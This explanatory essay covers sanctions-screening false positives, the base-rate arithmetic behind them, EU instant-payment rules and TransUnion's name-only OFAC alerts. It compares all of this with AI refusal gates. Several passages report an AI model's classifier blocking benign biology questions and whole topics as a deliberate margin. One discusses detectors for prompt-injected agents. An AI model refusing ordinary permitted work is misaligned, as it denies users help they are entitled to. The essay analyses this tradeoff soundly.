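# Bank sanctions screening, de-risking and what they predict for AI refusal gates

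## How screening gates work and why most of their alarms are false

In sanctions screening, banks, insurers and payment firms automatically compare customers and payments with official lists of people, companies and governments that the law shuts out of ordinary business. Nearly all the payments they stop turn out to be legitimate. Companies that run large AI models now put a similar check between the user and the model to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking. A gate is a check that a payment, request or action must pass before it goes ahead. Banks have run gates for much longer than AI companies, so their record is a reasonable place to look for predictions about AI gates.

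An ordinary insurance case shows how a gate can affect an innocent customer. In January 2024 a UK policyholder, called "Mr M" in the published decision, claimed on his home insurance for storm damage. His insurer, Great Lakes, agreed in May to pay him £200 for a temporary repair. In June it wrote that the payment had come back because the payee's name resembled one on a list kept by the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Great Lakes sent the money after checking Mr M's photo ID. He complained that a foreign agency had blocked his payment. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK financial firms and their customers, found that the insurer's own system, not OFAC, had stopped it. The ombudsman thought it reasonable for a UK firm to check foreign lists as well as British ones. Mr M got £50 for a two-week delay in issuing the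 payment.

The AI case is smaller still. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" set off a safety filter on Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic had announced that week. The filter switched the writer to a less capable model. A day or so later, Fable answered the same question normally.

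### From input to release

Both gates follow much the same steps. A program scores each input, and a score above a fixed threshold raises an alert, which flags the case as a possible match or danger. A person or a second system may then review the alert, and the case is released or blocked.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), which tests language models as alert reviewers, gives a clear example of a bank screening gate. The program converts the customer's name to lower case, strips accents and punctuation, and scores its similarity to every Latin-script name on the sanctions list. Each listed entry that scores 85 or more raises an alert, up to five per customer. Matching names by similar spelling is called fuzzy matching, and banks need it because the same name reaches them misspelt, abbreviated and transliterated in several ways.

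Screening also flags words that few people would connect to a sanctions target. Finextra's *Dog's breakfast* reports that Chase blocked a disabled man's $374 payment to his dog-walker because he had typed the dog's name, Dash, on the memo line, and it was too similar to Daesh, an Arabic acronym for Islamic State.

Reviewers are supposed to clear the false alarms. In the same test of language models, a 291-word policy lets the reviewer dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is someone else, so doubtful cases stay flagged. A date of birth that conflicts with every listed date is sufficient, but a minor discrepancy is not. A different name also suffices, though the policy treats variants of spelling, word order or transliteration as the same name.

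The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks that writes guidance on financial crime, describes an alert as a first step and not, by itself, an indication of sanctions risk. The Treasury's OFAC guidance, *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?*, similarly warns that software may flag transactions unconnected with any target, and calls human intervention critical. OFAC recommends that banks talk to OFAC staff before blocking anything, unless the match is exact or the bank has other grounds for thinking it has found a target.

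An AI gate relies on a classifier, a smaller AI system that labels a request, answer or action as allowed or not, because it has no list of names to compare with. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes rules for which biology content is in scope, generates training data from them, and trains the classifier on that data. When the classifier flags a request, the system uses a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At Fable's launch, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains, the classifiers screened every prompt before it reached the model, and in Anthropic's own apps Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones automatically. Nobody reviews a flagged prompt before the weaker model answers it, whereas Mr M could send his photo ID to someone.

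### Sanctions lists and strict liability

The list that caught Mr M exists to cut people off from American money. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes the main one, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. It holds thousands of names and name variants, among them terrorists, drug traffickers and people tied to targeted governments, along with ships and aircraft. Americans may not deal with anyone on it, and must freeze any of their property that comes into American hands. (OFAC's word for freezing is "blocking". A gate can block a payment in the looser sense of stopping it, without anyone freezing the money.)

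A bank that checks only the list can still violate sanctions. An unlisted company counts as sanctioned if listed persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Unlisted members of some targeted governments also count as sanctioned. Other sanctions cover a whole country or one sector of its economy.

US sanctions rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. Some programmes also bind foreigners, and no foreigner may cause an American person or company to break the rules. This last prohibition applies widely because a payment between two foreign countries can pass through an American bank.

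For firms that must comply, the important feature of sanctions law is strict liability. OFAC can in many cases fine a US person who neither knew nor had reason to know that a payment was prohibited. The maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation in January 2025.

In practice OFAC has a good deal of discretion. Under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), it weighs factors including whether the violation was wilful or reckless, how much the firm knew, and how good its compliance programme was. It may halve the base penalty for a firm that reports itself. The guidelines also set out a schedule of amounts by transaction size, starting at $1,000 for transactions under $1,000. So a bank that lets through one small prohibited payment by honest mistake is unlikely to pay anything near the maximum, but it could still be penalised, because good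 faith is only a mitigating factor.

Duane Morris, a law firm, describes how the Bank of Scotland opened an account in February 2023 for a man on the UK sanctions list. The bank's screening missed him because his passport transliterated his name from Cyrillic differently from the list. Twenty-four transactions worth a little over £77,000 followed, and the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), OFAC's British counterpart, fined the bank £160,000. OFSI complained, among other things, that the screening tool handled variant spellings too poorly. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) records a fine of £4.73 million for larger failures at Citibank's London branch, where slow review and escalation of alerts seem to have contributed to the breaches.

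Holding an innocent payment, by contrast, breaks no sanctions rule. The firm may receive a complaint, annoy a customer or lose £50, but the person whose name triggered the alarm bears most of the trouble. OFAC suggests that this person send the firm a screenshot of its public search tool, along with government ID showing how their details differ from those of the listed person. If the firm has already frozen the money, the person has to apply to OFAC for a licence to release it.

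### False positive rate and precision

A false positive is an innocent case that the gate flags or blocks. Two measures describe how common false positives are. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the gate flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are what the gate is meant to catch. A gate can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision.

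What links them is the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly bad before any check. With the detection rate as the share of bad cases that the gate catches, Bayes' theorem gives:

**precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)**

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both bad and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all cases that are flagged, rightly or wrongly.

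A hypothetical bank handles 10 million payments, 10 of which involve a sanctioned person. Its screening gate flags 99% of those 10 and 0.5% of the 9,999,990 innocent payments. That produces about 10 true alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so the gate's precision is about 0.02%, or one true match in roughly 5,000 alerts.

Better detection would barely raise precision, which would still be 0.02% if the gate caught all 10 sanctioned payments. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would leave 5,000 false alerts and raise precision to 0.2%. For even half the alerts to be true, the gate could flag only about one innocent payment in a million. However, a payment that passes the gate has only about a one in 100 million chance of involving a sanctioned person.

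The arithmetic is old and not specific to banks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because a group of 10,000 people will include one sick person and about a hundred healthy people who test positive.

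He then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from break-ins. A detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of around one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins with the same false positive rate, that share would fall only to about 58%, because it depends mainly on the false positive rate.

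AI gates have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors meant to catch AI agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in a web page or email. Attacks and other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in the eleven evaluations they audited. Real attacks are presumably much rarer. When they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacked, a detector that had scored respectably on a standard measure had a precision of 7.6%, which means it raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one.

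That figure implies a false positive rate of about 20%, assuming the detector caught 80% of new attacks. The researchers had set its threshold to catch that share of the attacks in its training data. On a test set made up half of attacks, the same detector would have had a precision of about 80%. So a developer can report a precision that is true of the test set but useless as a guide to what users will meet. The sanctions example has a base rate of one in a million, which is 20,000 times lower still.

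An average false positive rate also doesn't show who gets flagged. The Korea Daily's *Wells Fargo Stalled Transfer as the Recipient Had the Same Name* describes a Los Angeles man who sent money to a friend in South Korea for their old teacher's 90th birthday party. The bank stalled the transfer because the friend had the same name as a North Korean official. More than half of ethnic Koreans have the surname Kim, Lee or Park, so even an exact match on a Korean name is weak evidence, and people with common names can expect to be stopped repeatedly.

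The bank that stalled that transfer was not even the sender's own. Wells Fargo handled international transfers for the smaller bank that he had used. As HuffPost has reported, a simple transfer abroad may involve three banks, and software at any of them can hold it up. Three gates that each flagged 0.5% of innocent payments independently would between them flag about 1.5%. (Real gates compare the same names with many of the same lists, so they probably flag many of the same payments, and the true total would be lower.)

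### Where to set the threshold

Whether a gate is well set depends on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a miss, so low precision alone doesn't show that it is badly set. A smoke alarm that goes off for toast is still worth having if fires are bad enough. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general problem of making decisions when different errors carry different penalties.

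For a gate the rule takes only a few lines. Let *p* be the probability that a case is truly harmful, given everything the gate has to go on. Let *C* be the cost of a wrongful block and *L* the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the case does damage only if it was innocent, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Releasing it does damage only if it was harmful, so the expected cost of releasing is *p* × *L*. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

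**block when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)**

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a wrongful block, it is 1%. (A name score of 85 is a measure of spelling, and doesn't mean an 85% chance that the customer is the listed person. To apply the rule an operator has to find out how often cases with that score prove true.)

The answer depends heavily on whose costs *C* includes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrongful block costs £100, of which the customer bears £95 in late rent, lost time and worry, and the bank bears £5. A miss costs £50,000.

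| Costs that the operator counts | *C* | *L* | Block when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | £100 | £50,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Only the bank's own | £5 | £50,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Everyone's, with a catastrophic miss | £100 | £1 billion | about 1 in 10 million |

Leaving out the customer's share of the cost lowers the threshold for blocking twentyfold. Suppose the invented bank above, with its 50,000 false alerts and 10 true ones, blocked everything flagged. At the same costs per case, it would spend £250,000 on wrongful blocks and avoid about £495,000 in penalties, so the gate would pay for itself from the bank's point of view. With customers' losses included, the wrongful blocks would cost £5 million, about ten times the penalties avoided. A bank could end up doing this without anyone there being careless or hostile.

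The real incentives are less lopsided than the invented ones. Banks pay for false positives, because they need staff to review them. A software executive told HuffPost that big banks, card companies and payment processors each employ between 200 and 500 people to sift through alerts. Most alerts should also end in a delay and a release, as Mr M's did, which makes *C* much smaller than the cost of losing the payment outright. Even so, according to the same report, banks screen as broadly as possible because of strict liability and steep fines. The bank's *L* is the fine, while everyone else is concerned with the harm that the money does. If a single payment could fund a bombing, a threshold that seems to serve only the bank may be about right.

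The table's last row shows that when a miss would be catastrophic, even an operator that gives full weight to its users' trouble should block cases that are almost certainly harmless. Anthropic makes essentially this argument about Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Some of the blocked requests were very likely benign, and the company blocked them deliberately as what it calls a safety margin. The fallback makes the case for blocking a little stronger, because a user who gets a weaker answer loses less than one who gets none.

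A very large *L* and an uncounted *C* produce the same behaviour. If a gate blocks at one in 10 million, an outsider can't tell whether the company has thought hard about pandemics or gives little weight to the biology students it refuses. A bank can look up the fine for a prohibited payment, but nobody has a comparable figure for the harm that one chatbot answer could do, and a high enough guess will justify any threshold.

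### Over-compliance and de-risking

Over-compliance means blocking more than the law requires, to avoid penalties or the cost of checking. It is hard to identify in a particular case, because the law mostly forbids an outcome and leaves the method to the firm. OFAC's basic requirement is not to violate the sanctions, and it says that no single compliance programme suits everyone. In a dispute over a payment that Santander had blocked, the Financial Ombudsman Service called the bank's appetite for risk "a matter for its own commercial discretion". A customer arguing that a gate is too strict therefore has little in the way of a standard to cite.

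De-risking means ending or refusing service to a whole category of customers instead of judging each one. The cost rule may explain why a bank would do this. If checking a group's payments costs more than the group brings in, even a perfectly accurate gate loses money, and the bank's cheapest option is to serve none of these customers. HuffPost found similar reasoning applied to individuals, where the safe and simple option was often to stop doing business with whoever the software had flagged.

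Some policies fall between checking every case and dropping a whole category. *Bank acted correctly in putting hold on money from Iraq*, from the New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes one. A customer, "Zara", had $385,000 sent to her from a bank in Jordan in late 2020. When she told her own bank that the money originated in Iraq, it said it would have to return the funds because its sanctions policy ruled out any transaction involving certain countries. The next day it agreed to consider an exception if she supplied more information. Fable's launch gate was closer to this kind of rule than to fuzzy matching, because for a few weeks being about biology was almost enough to get a question stopped.

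## Sanctions screening of instant payments in Europe

An instant payment in euros has to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Software can check the names on it against a sanctions list in that time, but a person can't investigate an alert that quickly. European banks therefore used to reject the instant payments that their filters flagged, though nearly all of them were innocent. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to check their customers against the EU's lists every day and forbidden them to repeat that check on each instant payment.

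### How a payment filter scores a name

Payments travel between banks as messages made up of fields. According to the Wolfsberg Group, the fields that banks most commonly screen include the names of the sender and recipient, the names and identifier codes of the banks involved, the addresses, and the free-text line where the payer can write a note. The dog walker's payment was blocked because the dog's name, Dash, appeared in a line like this. Amounts, dates and reference numbers have no bearing on sanctions, so banks have no reason to screen them.

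The filter compares names with lists of people, companies and ships, and addresses with lists of countries and cities. Oracle's *Country*, a page from a software manual, describes a filter that takes the country from the address, the bank's identifier code and the international account number.

Before comparing anything, the filter normalises case, accents and punctuation, so that "Müller" and "MULLER" come out identical. Fuzzy matching deals with the differences that remain. One common method counts the edit distance between two names, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by length gives a score:

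**similarity = 1 − (edit distance / number of letters in the longer name)**

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, gives an example of how name matching goes wrong. Qanawat is a media company in Dubai, and Qanavat is an embargoed city in Iran. Replacing the *w* with a *v* turns the first name into the second, so the edit distance is 1. Both names have seven letters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/7, or about 86%.

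Whether that raises an alert depends on the threshold. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), written to support a new law on instant payments, gives 85% and 95% as examples of match levels at which filters flag a payment. At this score, a filter set at 85% would flag the payment to Qanawat, but one set at 95% would not.

The drawback of the higher setting is that it would miss one-letter misspellings of most people's full names, because a single wrong letter takes any name shorter than 20 letters below 95%. A bank can be fined when its filter handles variant spellings badly, as the Bank of Scotland was. Even 85% is too strict for short words. "Dash" and "Daesh" differ by one letter in five, which makes them 80% similar, so Chase's filter presumably used a lower threshold, a different score or a list of variants to match them.

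Besides misspellings, real filters must handle name variations such as reordered words, initials in place of first names, and words run together, all of which are among the Commission's examples. Plain edit distance works very badly for a swapped first name and surname, so a filter needs extra rules for such cases, and each extra rule makes it match more innocent people's names.

Street names can cause a different kind of false alarm. Older message formats put the recipient's name, street and town in one block of text, and the filter searches the whole block for the names of sanctioned countries. Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, gives the examples of Cuba Street in Wellington, New Zealand, Muhammad Ali Road in Mumbai, which can match a listed person, and Atlas Street in Stoke-on-Trent, which can match a listed ship. Because "Cuba" is an exact match, changing the match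 threshold would not prevent the alert. The filter would have to identify the word as part of a street name.

The newer ISO 20022 message format has separate fields for the street, town and country, so a filter can compare the list of countries with the country field alone. The Wolfsberg Group describes other ways banks can tune their filters, such as using exact matching for some lists and fuzzy matching for others, leaving out nicknames and short acronyms, and keeping a whitelist of customers whom staff have already cleared.

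Swift cites an estimate that better data could reduce false positives by 25–30%, but doesn't explain where the estimate comes from. It also cites industry figures that 5–10% of payments raise an alert and that 99% of alerts are false. If better data removed 30% of the false alerts, staff would have fewer alerts to review, but nearly 99% of the remaining alerts would still be false.

Swift warns that the richer messages could produce more hits, because they contain more text to match. A permitted "hybrid" address puts the town and country in separate fields but can leave the street in free text, as Swift's samples show. Cuba Street could therefore still trigger a false hit if a bank keeps searching that line for country names. The grace period for fully unstructured addresses ends in November 2026, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Our address converter and its inner workings*.

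### Ten seconds to review an alert

The Commission asked payment firms, most of them banks, how often sanctions screening flagged or rejected instant payments. The firms that gave numbers had flagged or rejected between 0.4% and 9.4% of their cross-border instant payments over the previous 12 months, with an average of 3.5%. They estimated that as many as 99.8% of the alerts were false. The average was about seven times the 0.5% of innocent payments flagged by the invented bank in the previous section.

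About 15 million instant euro payments crossed a border within the EU in 2020. If the average rejection rate of 3.5% applied to all of them, banks rejected about 525,000 that year.

The figures come from a written consultation of the payments industry that the Commission ran from March to June 2021. It received 51 replies, but only 11 banks supplied rejection rates, at a time when about 2,300 firms in the EU offered instant payments. The highest rate was more than 20 times the lowest, so a different 11 banks could easily have produced quite a different average.

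The European Commission calls 0.4–9.4% a rate of alerts in its main text and a rate of rejections in an annex. The annex explains that banks immediately rejected every instant payment they flagged, so the two rates should be the same.

The 99.8% figure deserves more suspicion. A bank can easily count its rejections, but it can only know that a rejected payment was innocent if someone investigates afterwards. The Commission attributes the figure to consultation replies and "industry feedback", and doesn't explain how the banks checked. The banks also stood to gain from a simpler rule, so they had some reason to stress how badly the old one worked.

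The true share of false alerts may have been even higher, though. If 0.2% of 525,000 alerts had been correct, banks would have caught about 1,050 payments involving sanctioned people in a year, or one in every 14,000 cross-border instant payments. That seems like a lot, since banks should already have frozen these people's European accounts. The safest reading is that filters stopped a few per cent of cross-border instant payments and that almost none of those involved a sanctioned person. To justify the new rule, EU lawmakers wrote only that the "large majority" of flagged payments proved innocent.

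Banks rejected close to 0% of ordinary transfers. Depending on the bank, the rejection rate for cross-border instant payments was a few times to thousands of times as high. The deadline for instant payments probably explains most of the gap. An ordinary transfer has until the end of the next business day to arrive, so if it raises an alert, the bank can hold it while someone compares dates of birth, and then release it. Part of the gap also exists because banks in some countries didn't screen domestic transfers one by one.

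An instant payment leaves no time for this. Under the current law, the recipient's bank must make the money available and confirm that it has done so within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in that time, the payer's bank must put the money back in the payer's account. A reviewer would have to open the alert, find out who both people were and reach a decision in less than ten seconds, possibly at three in the morning. (A language model could perhaps answer in time, if a bank were willing to trust it.)

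So the bank could either let a flagged payment through and risk a sanctions penalty, or reject it and annoy a customer. The cost rule in the previous section assumed that most false alerts end in a short delay. The deadline ruled out a delay, which made false alerts more harmful, but customers bore most of the added harm. The bank's penalty for a miss stayed the same, so banks had little reason to loosen their filters. The customer could sometimes still send the money as an ordinary transfer, which reduced the loss. Even so, some banks told the Commission that the problem had contributed to their decision to put off offering cross-border instant payments.

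### Checking the customer once a day

The Commission considered two remedies. The more modest one was to have only the payer's bank screen the payment. The payer's bank and the recipient's bank were each screening both names, so every cross-border instant payment went through the same check twice. Screening once would reduce the chances of a false alert, but any remaining alert would still mean a rejection. The other remedy was to start the ten-second clock only after a reviewer had finished, but the Commission concluded that the payment would then no longer be instant.

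The other remedy was to have each bank screen its own customers, rather than payments, against the EU's lists. Banks in some EU countries already did this for domestic payments, and the Commission considered it "likely to eliminate" false positives for instant payments.

The EU chose this second remedy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the Instant Payments Regulation, added Article 5d to the EU's rules on euro payments. Any bank that offers instant payments must check whether its customers are subject to an EU asset freeze or an EU ban on providing them with money. It must check immediately after any new listing or amendment takes effect, and at least once every calendar day. While an instant payment is under way, neither the payer's bank nor the payee's bank may check the payer or the payee against those lists again.

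Article 5d prescribes how banks must screen for sanctions and now prohibits them from checking every instant payment against the EU's asset-freeze list, even as a precaution. This prohibition is unusual, because a bank normally runs little risk of getting into trouble for adding a sanctions check.

The new arrangement should produce far fewer false alarms. Suppose a man has nearly the same name as someone on the list and makes 200 instant payments a year. Under the old system, either bank's filter could flag his name each time, and nobody had time to review the alerts, so he could have all 200 payments rejected. Under the new one, his own bank gets an alert when it checks its customers. It has his date of birth and a copy of his passport, and no ten-second deadline. Once the staff have cleared him, they don't need to look again until his details or the list change.

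A whitelist attached to the old filter could have done some of this. His own bank could have added him to one, but the other bank would have known little about him beyond a name and an account number, making it harder to judge whether he was safe to whitelist.

The scheme's weakness is that if one bank fails to notice that a customer is on the list, the bank receiving that customer's money will no longer catch the mistake. The regulation addresses this with penalties. Every member state must set the maximum fine for breaking Article 5d at no less than 10% of annual turnover for a firm and no less than €5 million for an individual. The original proposal would also have made a bank that neglected its checks liable for the losses of the other banks involved in the payment, but the final article does not include this rule.

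The European Commission's estimate that banks would save €5.5–7.6 billion a year in staff costs is probably too high. The Commission used a survey of compliance spending to estimate what banks spend on sanctions staff, then multiplied this by the share of euro transfers that banks screen one by one and by the share of transfers it assumed would become instant. This assumes that sanctions staff work only on euro transfers within the EU. Many also review payments to the rest of the world and check other countries' lists, which they must still do under the regulation. The Commission also assumed that 50–70% of transfers would become instant, when the share at the time was 11%.

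### What banks still screen

Article 5d covers only EU asset freezes and bans on providing money, and only for instant payments in euros within the EU. Banks remain free to act on everything else, including anti-money-laundering law, other kinds of EU sanctions, and the sanctions of individual member states and of countries outside the EU. A European bank with American business can therefore still screen every instant payment against OFAC's SDN List. The man in the example above might find that his payments still fail because of a different list.

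One of the remaining EU measures bans providing certain payment services to Russian nationals and to people and organisations in Russia. Baker McKenzie's *EU issues new FAQ guidance on the provision of payments services* reports that the Commission published guidance on the ban on 13 March 2026. According to another law firm's summary, Squire Patton Boggs' *EU sanctions update the new FAQ on payment services*, the Commission considers the firm that holds the customer's account best placed to check, and doesn't expect firms to screen every transaction exhaustively as it starts. Other firms in the chain must still make sure that they aren't providing a banned service themselves. The Commission therefore seems to apply similar reasoning outside Article 5d, though without prohibiting the extra check.

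German banks had raised the problem of overlapping rules before the law passed. The German Banking Industry Committee, writing for associations that represent more than 2,200 banks, objected strongly to much of the proposal, including its limits on fees, in its *Comments on the European Commission's proposal for a regulation* (2022). It was milder on sanctions screening, accepting that the change could help in principle. But it worried about how the change would fit with other sanctions rules and with banks' own measures against financial crime, and about whether daily checks were technically practical. It also asked why the change should apply only to instant payments when it might suit all mass payments within the EU.

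The final law addresses some of this by stating that the ban on repeat checks doesn't affect what banks do to comply with other sanctions or with money-laundering law. This settles the legal conflict but leaves many of the old alerts in place. Lawmakers kept the daily check. At a workshop in December 2021, national experts from 11 of the 19 participating countries had already told the Commission that all or most of their banks updated their customer lists regularly.

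Lawmakers also kept the rule limited to instant payments. The limit has some logic, since a bank can hold an ordinary transfer and release it later, but the German question was fair. If daily customer checks are safe enough for payments that nobody can recall, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be safe enough for slower ones. The Commission must report on the scope and effectiveness of Article 5d by October 2028.

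### The missing rejection figures

The law requires banks to report each year how many instant payments they reject because of EU asset freezes. The first reports were due in April 2025, but the European Commission did not issue the standard forms until that October, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1979* (2025). DNB's *Reporting obligations Instant Payment Regulation (IPR) now available in Reporting Service* (2026), a notice from the Dutch central bank, set a deadline of 9 April 2026 for figures going back to October 2022. On 10 April, the EBA (2026), the EU's banking regulator, told national authorities to send it the data so that it could pass them to the Commission. No rejection figures appear to have been published by early December 2026.

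The figures will be hard to interpret when they come out. On the form, banks enter the number of times they didn't carry out an instant payment or froze the money, so the count combines false alarms with real sanctions cases. It also leaves out payments that a bank rejected because of an American list. A steep fall after January 2025 would still be good evidence that the change worked, because few of the earlier rejections seem to have been correct.

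The use of instant payments is a poor substitute for these figures. *Sent in Ten Seconds* (Theal, 2026) compared banks in Luxembourg with payment and e-money firms that don't have to offer instant payments until 2027. The regulation raised the share of transfers that the banks sent instantly by about 1 percentage point in early 2025 and by up to 2 points late in the year. But Article 5d has applied since January 2025 to any firm that offers instant payments, including those in the comparison group, so the study can't separate the effect of the new screening rule from that of the rest of the law.

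The evidence for Article 5d is therefore still mostly a forecast, backed by the experience of banks that already screened domestic payments this way. Even so, checking customers should remove nearly all false positives from the lists it covers, while better message data might remove only 25–30% of false positives.

This predicts that an AI company will remove more false alarms by verifying users' identities and relaxing the gate for verified users than by retraining the classifier that screens every request. Programmes that give verified experts freer access to a model could test this. The prediction should hold best where the danger depends on who is asking, as with an asset freeze, which applies to a person whatever the payment is for. It should hold less well for subjects like biology, where a user whose identity has been verified can still ask for something dangerous.

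## TransUnion's false matches to the US sanctions list

For about a decade, TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, sold lenders a sanctions alert that compared only first and last names. The alert wrongly marked thousands of Americans as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. TransUnion also had dates of birth, which a European bank screening its own customers can use to clear most false matches. Two of the people wrongly marked, Sandra Cortez and Sergio Ramirez, sued and won. Ramirez's case reached the Supreme Court, which decided how many of the others could claim damages.

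### A refused sale in California

*Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes one such match. In February 2011 Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law, chose a car and agreed terms. The dealer ran a joint credit check on the couple. TransUnion had put an alert on the first page of Ramirez's report saying that his name matched one in the OFAC database. The salesman told him he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car.

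Anyone who read TransUnion's alert could have seen that it was wrong, because it gave details of the two listed men whom Ramirez supposedly matched. Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre was born in 1951 and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera in the 1960s, while the customer, Sergio L. Ramirez, was born in 1976. A bank's alert reviewer could have dismissed the match on the birth dates alone, but the salesman declined to look into it and told Ramirez to contact TransUnion.

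He eventually agreed to sell the car to Ramirez's wife, who applied for credit on her own and had the car about an hour later. Selling to her would have been a poor precaution if he had seriously suspected her husband of terrorism, so it seems more likely that he just wanted a contract without an alert on it.

### Nobody checked the match

Accuity, a software vendor, compared Ramirez's name with OFAC's list, TransUnion passed the match on to the dealer, and the dealer acted on it. According to Plaintiff Magazine, the dealer had sent TransUnion his full name, birth date, Social Security number and address, but TransUnion checked only his first and last name.

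Before TransUnion put a tax lien or a bankruptcy on someone's file, it required at least one identifier besides the name. Sanctions alerts were the only information it collected by name alone. The trial judge noted in a 2017 order, reprinted with the Ninth Circuit opinion, that two other companies, Experian and DealerTrack, also screened Ramirez that month and correctly reported that he was not on the list.

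Each party could say someone else was responsible. TransUnion argued that its customers had asked for name-only matches. It told consumers by letter that financial institutions had to verify whether a potential match was the listed person. The dealer sent Ramirez to TransUnion, and so did the Treasury when he phoned. TransUnion's staff then told him repeatedly that his report had no alert on it.

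TransUnion may also have earned money from false matches until it was sued. Plaintiff Magazine reports, based on trial counsel's account, that the bureau charged merchants an extra fee each time it reported a match. The Ninth Circuit's opinion doesn't mention the fee, so the claim deserves some caution.

### A tenfold cut in false positives

Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) describes an earlier lawsuit against the company. Sandra Jean Cortez sued in 2005 after TransUnion told a car dealership that she matched Sandra Cortes Quintero, who was on the sanctions list. Cortez was born in 1944 and Cortes Quintero in 1971. TransUnion kept the alert in place for years despite Cortez's efforts to have it removed. A jury awarded her $50,000 for the harm and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000.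 The jurors also added a handwritten note to the verdict form, urging TransUnion to completely revamp its business practices.

In August 2010 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the verdict and called the failure to compare birth dates "reprehensible". That October, OFAC officials wrote to TransUnion that they were still hearing from people harmed by its false alerts. They warned that a product without rudimentary checks "can create more confusion than clarity and cause harm to innocent consumers".

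In November 2010 TransUnion changed its alert to call a flagged consumer a "potential match" instead of a "match", although Ramirez's report still had the old wording three months later. It also stopped accepting similar spellings, such as Cortes for Cortez, and required first and last names to match exactly. According to the Ninth Circuit, this cut the false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. TransUnion still did not compare birth dates. It asked Accuity for further improvements but did not get them until 2013.

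Lowering the false positive rate to 0.5% would have reduced the number of false alerts from about 50,000 to about 5,000 for every million innocent people whom lenders checked. But TransUnion could not show that any alert it had ever sold was correct, so the alert's known precision was zero both before and after the change.

If one applicant in a million really was on the list and the software always caught that person, precision would have risen from about one in 50,000 to one in 5,000. The true rate may well have been lower, because a listed trafficker has little reason to apply for an American car loan under his own name.

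The alert may have caught sanctioned people even though no match was confirmed, because a lender who recognised a real trafficker might have told OFAC but not TransUnion. Trial evidence showed that none of the more than 8,000 people in Ramirez's lawsuit was on the list. That evidence is limited, because they had all asked TransUnion for their own credit files, which a listed person is presumably less likely to do. Still, TransUnion had good reason to look for an example before the trial, and it would probably have found one if the alert had regularly caught sanctioned people.

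Comparing birth dates would have helped much more than the changes TransUnion made. If the birth years of innocent namesakes are spread evenly over 60 years, checking the year alone would clear about 59 in 60 false alerts, leaving about 80 of the 5,000. The actual reduction would be smaller because birth dates on a sanctions list can be incomplete, as one of Ramirez's supposed matches shows. Checking the year would also lose few true matches, whereas requiring exact spelling lets through a listed person whose name a lender spells differently, as happened with the Bank of Scotland's screening.

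### Two letters

Until 2011 TransUnion did not disclose the alerts to consumers who asked for their credit files. After the Cortez ruling it began to tell them, but in a separate letter. The file it sent Ramirez on 28 February 2011 came with instructions for disputing errors and didn't mention OFAC. He thought the problem might have been solved. The next day TransUnion sent a second letter, "as a courtesy", telling him that his name was considered a potential match to the OFAC database. This letter didn't include instructions for disputing the match or mention that lenders would see an alert on the first page of his report.

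Ramirez cancelled a family holiday in Mexico and consulted a lawyer. On the lawyer's advice, he wrote "please get me off the ofac list" in a handwritten note to TransUnion, which removed the alert. The company reviewed every disputed alert by hand and removed them all. Human review therefore seems to have worked very well for those who reached it. But TransUnion reviewed an alert only after a consumer had discovered it and worked out how to complain, and a lender might already have seen it by then.

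TransUnion's general counsel had assured the Treasury that the letters explained how to have a potential match blocked from future reports. A TransUnion executive conceded at trial that they did not. In July 2011 the company finally began printing the alerts on the files it sent to consumers.

### The award and TransUnion's defence

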